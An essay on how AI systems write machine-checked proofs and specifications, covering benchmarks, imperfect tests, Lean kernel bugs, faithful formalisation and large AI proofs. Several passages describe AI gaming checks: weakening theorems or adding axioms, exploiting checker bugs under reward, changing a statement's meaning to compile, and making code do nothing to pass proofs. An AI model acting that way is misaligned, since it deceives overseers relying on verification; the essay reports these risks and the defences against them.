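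Those tests had become too easy, so Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one called AEGIS. An AI agent writes solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates them into Lean. Another agent then writes candidate specifications, which are statements about each program that the prover can't change. AEGIS has 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate specifications. EasyProver proved 1,054 (52.7%) of a sample of 2,000 specifications, with half an hour for each. It proved 67% of those about easy puzzles and 38% of those about hard ones. Nobody has proved or refuted the rest, so some may be false.

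These statements are hard to prove because the programs are real implementations, in which numbers can overflow and a loop can read past the end of a list. One 67-line program sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately. Its theorem is only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the same length, yet the file containing the proof is 336 lines long. EasyProver failed to prove a similar theorem about a 66-line merge sort. Each puzzle is a single function that keeps no data between calls, so the puzzles are much simpler than an operating system.

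EasyProver is mixed evidence that proof-writing will arrive long before software design. A checker evidently helps even without special training, because a model can search until the checker accepts a proof. But a general-purpose model wrote the proofs, and improvements to such models may also help with software design. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using AEGIS for reinforcement learning but have not yet tried it.

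### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect checker, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Software tests are not perfect, because they cover only some inputs. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. If a fraction p of attempts is right, and the tests accept every right program and a fraction f of wrong ones, they accept any given attempt with probability s = p + f(1 − p). The chance of ending up with a right program after N attempts is

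(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

If the tests accept 2% of wrong programs, s is 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.069.

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Tests that accept 2% of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 72.5% |

About 28% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong (19 of every 69). More attempts produce more accepted programs, but the same share of them is wrong. To get that share below 1%, the tests would have to accept no more than about one of every 1,900 wrong programs.

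The problem is worse on harder tasks, which are the ones that need retries. If the model is right only 0.5% of the time, 80% of the programs that pass the same tests are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in two sets of simple programming tasks, where programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited retries still could not match a single attempt by a stronger one. With a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

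The 99.4% is optimistic too, because real attempts aren't independent. Iyengar gives the example of a small Llama model that solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, ten independent attempts would solve 96% of them. The model's actual rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves about a third of them. In an extreme case, a model might prove a tenth of all statements half the time and the rest never. Its average would be 5%, but 100 attempts would prove only about 10% of the statements. A perfect checker prevents false successes, but it can't supply a missing idea. Training can help the model find one, as AlphaProof's practice on variants was meant to do.

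### When nonsense is harmless

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring verification into mainstream software engineering. His argument is partly economic. So far, proofs have usually cost developers more than bugs do, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI makes proofs cheaper and also more valuable, because a proof could replace some of the human review that AI-written code would otherwise need. Invalid proofs that the AI makes up do no harm, because a proof checker rejects them.

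This is a strong argument for proofs, but harmless attempts still cost money, and a failed search may produce nothing useful. EasyProver failed on nearly half the AEGIS sample. The checker safely rejected those attempts, but the statements remain unproved.

The checker also doesn't reject nonsense in a specification. Kleppmann accepts this and expects the difficulty to move to writing specifications. He thinks AI can help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of losing some meaning in translation is manageable. But it is harder to train a model to write specifications than to write proofs. A weak specification is easy to satisfy, so rewarding a model only when verification succeeds doesn't encourage strong ones. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore adds a reward for each impossible behaviour that a specification rules out. That reward depends on a list of test cases,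 so it has the same weakness as other software tests.

A model that can edit the whole file may also cheat by weakening the theorem, leaving a gap marked `sorry`, or assuming what it needs as an axiom. EasyProver prevents this by freezing the statement and refusing gaps and unapproved axioms. This works only if somebody else has written the statement, so proof-writing assistance starts from a specification that a person has approved.

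### What software design lacks

Unlike most software designs, a theorem comes with a complete criterion of success. A request for "a secure base for small devices" leaves open which attacks matter and how much speed a customer would give up for safety. Even when everyone agrees on what the program should do, some designs are much easier to change later than others. Stroebl and colleagues note that simplicity and modularity (how cleanly a program divides into parts) are hard to test automatically.

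Feedback on a design is also slower than feedback on a proof. In EasyProver, Lean takes about 0.2 seconds to process an attempt once its libraries are loaded, so one worker could process over 400,000 attempts in a day. Large proofs take longer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a mathematician who ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a 96-core machine. But even compiling a proof of that size is quick compared with finding out whether a program's structure can accommodate three years of new requirements.

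Theorem proving also takes place in a closed world. Hubert and colleagues compare it to "a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment". AlphaProof can return to any earlier point in a proof and try something else, and Lean will respond exactly as before. A company can't release a payment system to the same customers a thousand times, and other companies may change the services the system depends on between releases.

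Proof-writing sometimes requires building new theories. Hubert and colleagues say AlphaProof worked within a known library of concepts, and they expect theory-building to be much harder. Large software proofs may require similar work, since the seL4 team had to find more than 150 invariants before it could prove the main result.

### A difference of degree?

Coding agents also learn from automatic grading, because developers run tests on the programs the agents write. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes software as easier to check automatically than ordinary text but harder than a formal proof. On this view, automatic proof checking gives proof-writing only a modest advantage, and coding may not be far behind.

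Training tolerates errors in the tests better than retrying does. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), reinforcement learning with unreliable tests still improves a model as long as the tests are more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. If they are more likely to accept a wrong answer, the model gets worse. Tests that accept every right program and 2% of wrong ones easily meet the condition for improvement, even though 28% of the programs they accept in the earlier example would be wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training coding models on deliberately corrupted test results.

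But its controlled experiments used random errors rather than persistent blind spots, which matter more. If no test fills the disk, a program that loses data when the disk is full will pass as often as one that doesn't, so training on those tests won't steer the model towards the safer program. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) describes the limited coverage of unit tests as part of a "verification ceiling" on training. It also found that choosing training examples by a language model's judgement instead of tests worked as well or better in some settings. If that extends to judging whole designs, developers could train models for design without a complete set of tests, though the models would also learn the judge's mistakes.

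The objection is therefore convincing for ordinary programming, where somebody has already decided what the program must do and can write tests for most of it. It is much weaker for deciding what to build and for maintaining software over many years. A proof checker may therefore give proof-writing only a short lead over coding but a longer one over autonomous software design.

### Can the checker be trusted?

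The retry calculation assumed that the checker never accepts a wrong proof. But Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July 2026. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July, and de Moura published his account on 1 August.

The bug concerned nested inductive types, which are data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. Under some conditions, the kernel dropped part of the definition without checking it. An invalid expression there could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's normal interface would have caught the invalid expression, so exploiting the bug required sending the definition straight to the kernel. A model is unlikely to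 do that by accident, but one rewarded for accepted proofs might find such a bug, and training would then reinforce exploiting it.

The obvious defence, a second checker, can also fail. The false proof passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda lacked the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, already fixed in the newest version, and the proof used both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied the kernel's method for these types, including its bug.

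Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. He would rather make the kernel smaller, as HOL Light does, and build features such as recursive data types outside it. Two days later, de Moura gave some evidence that extra checkers do help. An AI cybersecurity system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Both approaches seem worthwhile, since a smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs and a separately written checker is unlikely to have the same bugs as the kernel.

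After fixing the kernel, Lean's developers added the attack to their regression tests and made nanoda part of their online checking service by default. The fix did not protect anyone still using an old version, and Lean (2026) warned that the attack worked even with Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, which EasyProver also uses. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) reports that by December the online service was running six kernel checks, although all six accepted a deliberately misstated version of a famous conjecture.

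Some developers are also verifying the checkers. Kleppmann assumed this had already happened, but lean4lean's proof did not yet cover inductive types when the bug appeared. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, an interview with Lorica (2026), de Moura said in October that Lean had two verified checkers and would soon have a third. Lean's underlying logic looks sound. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result that translates a version of it into standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. De Moura likewise attributes the July bug to the program, not the theory.

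More bugs will probably turn up, partly because AI is good at finding them. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find another kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug outside the kernel, found while using GPT-5.6, that made Lean appear to accept a tiny proof of the theorem. But a proof is a file that anyone can check again. Engineers can rerun a fixed checker on every proof they rely on and see which ones fail, with little human effort. A company that discovers a flaw in how it judged its software designs has to review them all again.

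## Does verifying software need the same skills as designing it?

Verifying software takes some, but not all, of the skills needed to design it. Finding a proof of a given statement is a lot like programming, and general coding agents are now very good at it. Deciding what to prove is closer to software design, and no checker can test whether the decision was right. If verification needed every skill that design needs, any AI system that could verify an operating system could also design one, and reliable proof-writing would not arrive before autonomous software design.

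### Coding agents that write proofs

For years, researchers built specialized systems to write proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Each system used a model for a narrow task, such as predicting the next proof step, inside a search procedure that people had designed. These systems proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their various benchmarks.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) dropped the search procedure in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They gave whole lemmas (theorems used to prove bigger ones) to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing a method. When Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the failing line, the error message and the remaining goal, and it could try again up to 30 times. Using Claude Opus 4.7, it proved every lemma in four collections.

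| Collection | Subject | Lemmas proved | Proved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | reasoning about programs whose threads share memory | all 4,257 | 79% |
| RustBelt | safety of Rust's standard libraries | all 217 | 73% |
| reglang | regular languages | all 318 | 76% |
| iris-lean | parts of Iris that nobody had yet moved to Lean | all 72 | 90% |

Rango, one of the purpose-built systems, had proved barely one in eight of the reglang theorems. The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma, with no human help.

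The agent's freedom probably explains only part of the improvement, because Opus 4.7 is also stronger than the models the earlier systems used. In the same set-up, the open model Kimi K2.6 proved every lemma in a sample of 40 with short proofs, but it often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines. Memorisation could also have helped, since the Iris proofs are public. Kan and colleagues cut off the agent's internet access and found that, apart from trivial cases, its proofs differed from the published ones. The 72 Lean proofs were new, although Rocq versions of the same material already existed.

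The agent looked for similar lemmas nearby and adapted their proofs, searched the code for definitions, and gave up on approaches that weren't working. A programmer changing an unfamiliar program does much the same. Better coding agents should therefore write better proofs, which makes it less likely that reliable proof-writing will come long before autonomous software design.

But the agent didn't write any of the statements it proved. Experts had spent more than a decade choosing Iris's definitions and arranging its theorems so that each one follows from earlier ones. How they divide the material seems to matter. The agent proved 76% of the 49 lemmas in the Rocq version on the first attempt, and 90% in the Lean version, which splits the same mathematics into 72 lemmas. A library that experts have already divided into small steps is much easier to prove than a program with no lemmas.

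### Why large proofs are engineering

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an account from 2025, describes the rest of the work. A researcher at Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, used Claude Code to turn an old research paper about concurrent programs into Lean. The work involved five tasks:

1. deciding which concepts and theorems the theory needs
2. expressing them with Lean's types and libraries
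3. breaking large theorems into lemmas
4. proving each lemma
5. working out why Lean has rejected something

The researcher had first tried some specialised proof-writing models, but they were designed only for the fourth task and were of little use even there. The hardest moments came when an earlier decision proved wrong. At one point, a theorem about combining operations was false because of the data type that represented those operations. Fixing this required switching to finite maps, which are lookup tables with a limited number of entries, and rewriting several definitions and proofs. Programmers do the same kind of work when they find they have chosen the wrong data structure. Claude Code made the change on its second attempt, under close supervision.

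The researcher acted as a "project manager", giving the agent one stage of the plan at a time, and estimated that the project took longer than it would have by hand. The worst mistakes were rare misunderstandings. Lean couldn't catch them because they were in the definitions, which made up over 60% of the code. The agent also wrote the misunderstandings into its comments and later relied on those comments.

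AI agents have improved greatly since then. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that they can now organise very large proofs, so much of the project manager's job may no longer be needed. But how the work is divided still matters. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI translated a textbook from Rocq to Lean and proved the translations correct. When a model tried to handle a statement and all its dependencies at once, each additional dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. The team got much better results by giving the model the verified dependencies and asking for one new piece at a time. Software engineers divide large programs into modules for the same reason.

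Large proofs also need maintenance. After one small change to seL4, re-verification took a person-year. So building a large proof and building a large program use many of the same skills.

A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, even in a badly organised proof, whereas a badly organised program may pass all its tests. An AI system can therefore try several ways of organising a proof and keep one that the checker accepts, just as it can retry a single lemma.

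This doesn't apply to the definitions that the final theorem uses, because changing them changes what the theorem means. But these definitions can be a small part of the code. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra with a famously long proof. According to Xena, the file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. A person could leave the other 98% to the checker. Reading 5,600 lines is still a lot of work, slightly more than reading the abstract specification of seL4.

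### Choosing what to prove

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) uses the example of a concurrent queue, which lets several threads of a program add and remove items at the same time. "The queue is correct" is not yet a theorem because it could refer to several properties, and a queue can have one without the others.

| Property | What it guarantees | An unsuitable queue that has it |
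|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | the queue never touches memory it shouldn't | one that throws every item away |
| First-in, first-out order | items come out in the order they went in | one that blocks every thread while one thread is paused |
| Lock freedom | some thread can always make progress, even if others are paused | one that returns items in the wrong order |

All three unsuitable queues could come with a valid proof. Both the verifier and the designer have to decide which properties matter, and that depends on how the queue will be used. Order is essential for bank payments but hardly matters for a batch of photographs that need resizing. Lock freedom complicates the code, which may be worthwhile in a device that must respond within a millisecond but not in a program that runs overnight.

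Someone also has to choose the assumptions. A proof may assume that the computer never runs out of memory, or that a function the queue calls never calls back into the queue. If either assumption is false in practice, the theorem is still true but doesn't describe what the program does.

Tolmach and Klaus raise the separate problem of whether the theorem is about the real program. If an AI model reads some code and writes its own version in Lean, it may leave out an error case, and a proof about the Lean version won't reveal the omission. Automatic translation by fixed rules is safer, because repairing a faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that AI alone is not enough, but the queue example is still convincing.

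### Does the statement match the intention?

People who agree on what to prove can still write it down wrongly. On the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The first definition below follows his example, and the second corrects it.

```lean
def FermatWrong : Prop :=
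  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

def FermatRight : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts both as meaningful statements, but the first is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard's first test for any AI-generated proof is therefore to compare the formal statement with the one the author meant. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers. For around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

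A false statement like `FermatWrong` is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove it and the failure may alert someone to the mistake. A wrong statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus. Under certain conditions, a function f has a maximum, which means there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the writer swaps "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true, since x can be the same point as y. Lean would accept the proof, and nothing in the result would show that the statement isn't about maxima.

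Reading the statement alone may not reveal the problem. The statement's meaning also depends on definitions elsewhere and on unwritten conventions, as Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. In Lean's mathematical library, for example, the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix is the zero matrix. Someone who doesn't know this could easily write a false theorem about matrices that looks correct.

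### How well AI translates mathematics

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully AI models translate theorem statements into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and AI judges gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
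| GPT-5.2, no tools | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no tools | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Compiler feedback enabled GPT-5.2 to produce 149 more translations that compiled, but only 82 more that were faithful. An agent that is trying to satisfy the compiler can do so by changing the meaning. When people reviewed the 67 translations by the full GPT-5.2 agent that compiled but failed the faithfulness test, they agreed that 54 were wrong. (An earlier version of the study gave 89.5% and 60.5% for this agent, and some articles still quote those figures.)

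The newer models have largely closed the gap. The judge rejected 54 of their translations in total, but a review by two AI models found real errors in only four. In most of the others, the judge was mistaken or the textbook statement was faulty. The true rate of faithful translations may be well above 83%. But nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the newer models may have seen these textbooks in training.

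Translating mistakes faithfully is a separate skill. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took correct reasoning steps, made them wrong, and checked whether the Lean versions were wrong too. One altered step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). Kimina, a model trained specifically to translate into Lean, declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

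All four specially trained models often removed errors in this way, and the one that was best at translating correct steps generally did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less. *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that checks students' proofs, found a similar pattern. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, often because it had fixed the student's mistake to get the step to compile.

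This tendency matters for software because customers' requirements can be mistaken or contradict one another. An engineer would want to know about the conflict, but a model that resolves it without reporting it may choose a solution the customer would have rejected.

### How well AI specifies software

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each problem, the models had to write a specification for Verus, the Rust verifier, describing which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The researchers ran each specification on official test cases and on "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devise to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. These three models each had a budget of only $2.50 per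 problem, and newer models have since replaced them.

One result casts some doubt on the idea that verification will come first. When researchers tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, it wrote working Python programs for 153 of them. The model may have had much more practice with Python than with Verus, although it made relatively few syntax errors. Either way, a model that can write a program can't necessarily specify it correctly. If AI had to write its own specifications, reliable verification could arrive later than reliable programming.

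A verifier can accept a program and its proof even when the specification is too weak. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-written specifications for 762 tasks. Of the specifications for which Verus accepted the program and proof, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. One task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The AI's specification required a list of the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

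A warning doesn't prove that a specification is wrong, because Verus may just have failed to prove it equivalent to the reference specification. The reference may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references for review and found probable defects in 36.

Real systems are harder to describe than competition problems. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models the code of eleven systems and asked for descriptions in TLA+, a language for describing systems where many things happen at once. It then compared each description with recordings of the real system running. Models from mid-2025 did almost perfectly on a spinlock, a simple lock of about 200 lines. On Etcd, a widely used system for storing data across several computers, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a description good enough to compare, and that description matched 8% to 15% of the system's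 actions.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?* (2026) reports newer tests in which leading models' descriptions of systems scored nearly 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on having the safety and progress properties they should. The models tended to describe the textbook version of a system. For example, Claude's description of Etcd was essentially the one in the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the method Etcd uses. Its description of ZooKeeper, another distributed system, kept every vote a server had cast, whereas the real code replaces the old vote with the new one.

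Those scores are for models without an agent's tools. SIGOPS adds that coding agents such as Claude Code are already strong at this kind of work, and that Specula, a specialised agent from the team behind the benchmark, gets full marks for matching the code and for the required properties. AI can improve quickly at matching code, because a computer can compare the description with what the system does. But an accurate description of Etcd will include any bugs Etcd has, and we can't tell from recordings of the system whether it does what its users need.

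### Ready-made specifications

Many useful specifications need little judgement. Almost nobody wants a program to crash, read past the end of a list or corrupt its own memory. Experts can define these failures once for a whole programming language, as RustBelt does for memory safety in Rust, and the definition then applies to any program in that language. Such guarantees are limited, since a queue that discards every item can satisfy them, but they are still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors.

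Existing tests can help check a specification, but ordinary tests mostly record correct answers, and a specification that is too weak will accept all of those. When Agarwal and colleagues checked only whether specifications accepted valid inputs and correct answers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77%. Its score fell to 58% when they added invalid inputs and wrong answers, which a good specification should reject. Most of these came from the hacks. Asking an AI model to judge the specifications was a poor substitute for the tests, as GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

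A published standard can also serve as a specification if it defines the right output in enough detail. So can an older program that people trust. If engineers want a faster version, they can ask for a proof that it gives the same output as the original for every input. They can also run both programs on many generated inputs and compare the results, which takes less work but covers only the inputs tried.

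The new program then inherits any bugs in the old one. AI models can also mistake bugs for requirements. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for faulty programs, and only about a quarter of the programs got one that matched the original requirement. Specifications that wrongly accepted a faulty program usually did so because the code had misled the model, not just because they were too weak.

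In Theorem Labs' translation of a Rocq textbook into Lean, people had to approve only one specification, a definition of "equivalent" that covered all 1,276 statements. For each statement, a program generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. An AI model writes the translation, another tool converts it back into Rocq, and the model proves that the result is equivalent to the original.

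AI completed 1,237 of the statements by itself. Six very hard statements were holding up the rest, and people solved those in about 15 hours. AI then finished the other 33. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years of work.

Defining a correct translation took expert judgement. The obvious definition treats any two true statements as equivalent, so "true" would count as a correct translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The team therefore also required the two statements to have matching structure. A mistake in the definition could have affected every translation.

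The method suits tasks that keep a program's behaviour the same, such as translating it, speeding it up or reorganising it. Theorem Labs argues that much of the work of adding features to a large program is also of this kind. That may be true, but no existing program specifies the new part of a feature.

### Which kinds of verification can be separated from design?

Verification needs little design skill when something has already settled what the program should do.

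| Task | Where the specification comes from | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out crashes and memory errors | one definition per programming language | very little |
| Translating or speeding up a trusted program | the original program | whether the original is right |
| Implementing a detailed standard | the standard | filling its gaps |
| Verifying an existing system such as a kernel | people choose the important properties | which properties and assumptions matter |
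| Verifying a new kind of system | nobody has written it yet | most of what the system should do |

AI could become reliable at the first two tasks well before it can design software by itself. The third is similar if the standard is good. To verify an existing kernel, AI also has to invent the lemmas and invariants, which takes much the same engineering skill as structuring a large program. Proof-writing could still become reliable first in this case, but mainly because a checker can reject bad attempts.

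In the last case, choosing the specification is a large part of the design. An AI system that could do it reliably without help would already have much of the skill that autonomous design requires. If a person chooses the specification, AI can write the proofs without that skill, but the work can go no faster than people can decide what they want and check that the formal specification matches it.

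## What has AI proved so far, in mathematics and about software?

By the end of 2026, AI had written machine-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and about software that millions of people use. Several of these proofs are dozens of times longer than the seL4 proof, but length alone doesn't show much, because an AI agent has little reason to keep a proof short. To judge how close AI is to reliable proof-writing, we also need to know what people contributed and how often the same methods fail.

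### Answers and papers

The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. But FrontierMath scores are based on final answers, which a model can get right without a valid proof.

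In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Xena reports that around 45% came with some Lean code, though the same post counts 290 results with code, which would be 40%. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. In some papers, the Lean code leaves out the main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, proves only Corollary 5.4.

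### Formalising a known proof

Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check it. Andrew Wiles published his 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote one in 11 days. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Their proof is 13 million lines long, over five times the size of Lean's Mathlib library.

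The only human input on the mathematics came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally told Claude which parts to do first. People had already written the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, and a program confirmed that Claude's version matched it, so nobody had to trust Claude to state the theorem correctly.

People did design the system that organised the work. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University designed. It keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to try next. It also stores statements separately from proofs, so Lean has less to recompile. The whole effort used about six billion output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

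Axiom relied on AI for both the proof and the statement of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom used an AI-written library. Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

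That is decent evidence against some mistakes. If one definition described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. But a definition loose enough to cover groups it shouldn't would make the theorem easier to prove, and nothing would look wrong.

Ordinary mathematicians now formalise their own papers too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI to formalise two joint papers in Lean within a month of first trying in February 2026. More than a dozen people in his field have since done the same. He found that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check that the AI had stated his theorems correctly. He sometimes guides the definitions and statements himself and sometimes leaves nearly everything to the model.

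### Finding a new proof

AI has failed much more often at finding proofs that nobody knows. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a language model with Lean, solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried (about 3%) and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers (about 9%), according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Some open conjectures are false, and others may need ideas far beyond current mathematics, so it would be unreasonable to expect a rate near 100%.

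Some apparent discoveries are solutions that had already been published. The mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, and 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

Claude's new proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checkers accept it. When it came out at the end of November, no human had read it and nobody could explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians usually want that explanation as much as the theorem. Engineers who need to know that a program can't corrupt its memory lose much less if nobody reads the proof.

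Proving software correct falls between formalising a known proof and finding a new one. Usually nobody has written down why a program is correct, so the AI has no written proof to follow, and the program may have a bug that makes the claim false. But the programmer normally had some reason to think the code would work, and the argument is more often long and fiddly than deep. Success rates on open problems therefore understate how well AI can do at proofs about software, and the work on Fermat's Last Theorem probably overstates it.

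### Small programs in 2025

In 2025, AI could verify only small programs, and not very reliably. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write, for each one, a program and a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

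Dafny and Verus send most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write much more of the proof. The tasks also differed between languages, so the languages alone don't explain the differences between the three figures. A year later, EasyProver settled every task in VERINA, a similar test in Lean, although it only had to write the proofs.

### Fuzz tests as theorems

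Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company. The two companies avoided having to write specifications by reusing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to try to crash it. Developers of many open-source libraries have already written such tests for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs them.

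Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the method works:

1. The system compiles a library and one of its fuzz tests into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. The compiler adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
2. A tool combines this program with mathematical descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, and generates a theorem. It states that for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally.
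3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library to fix it. The tool then generates a new theorem about the changed program, and Claude proves that one.

Claude could cheat at the fourth step, because the easiest way to stop a program crashing is to make it do nothing. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised changes, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited every change.

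Claude proved the theorems for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length at 180 million lines, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) mentions a billion. The lower figure is more plausible. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, reports that a typical program had about 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, and 239 proofs of that length would total about 143 million lines.

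Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Other bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing rarely uses.

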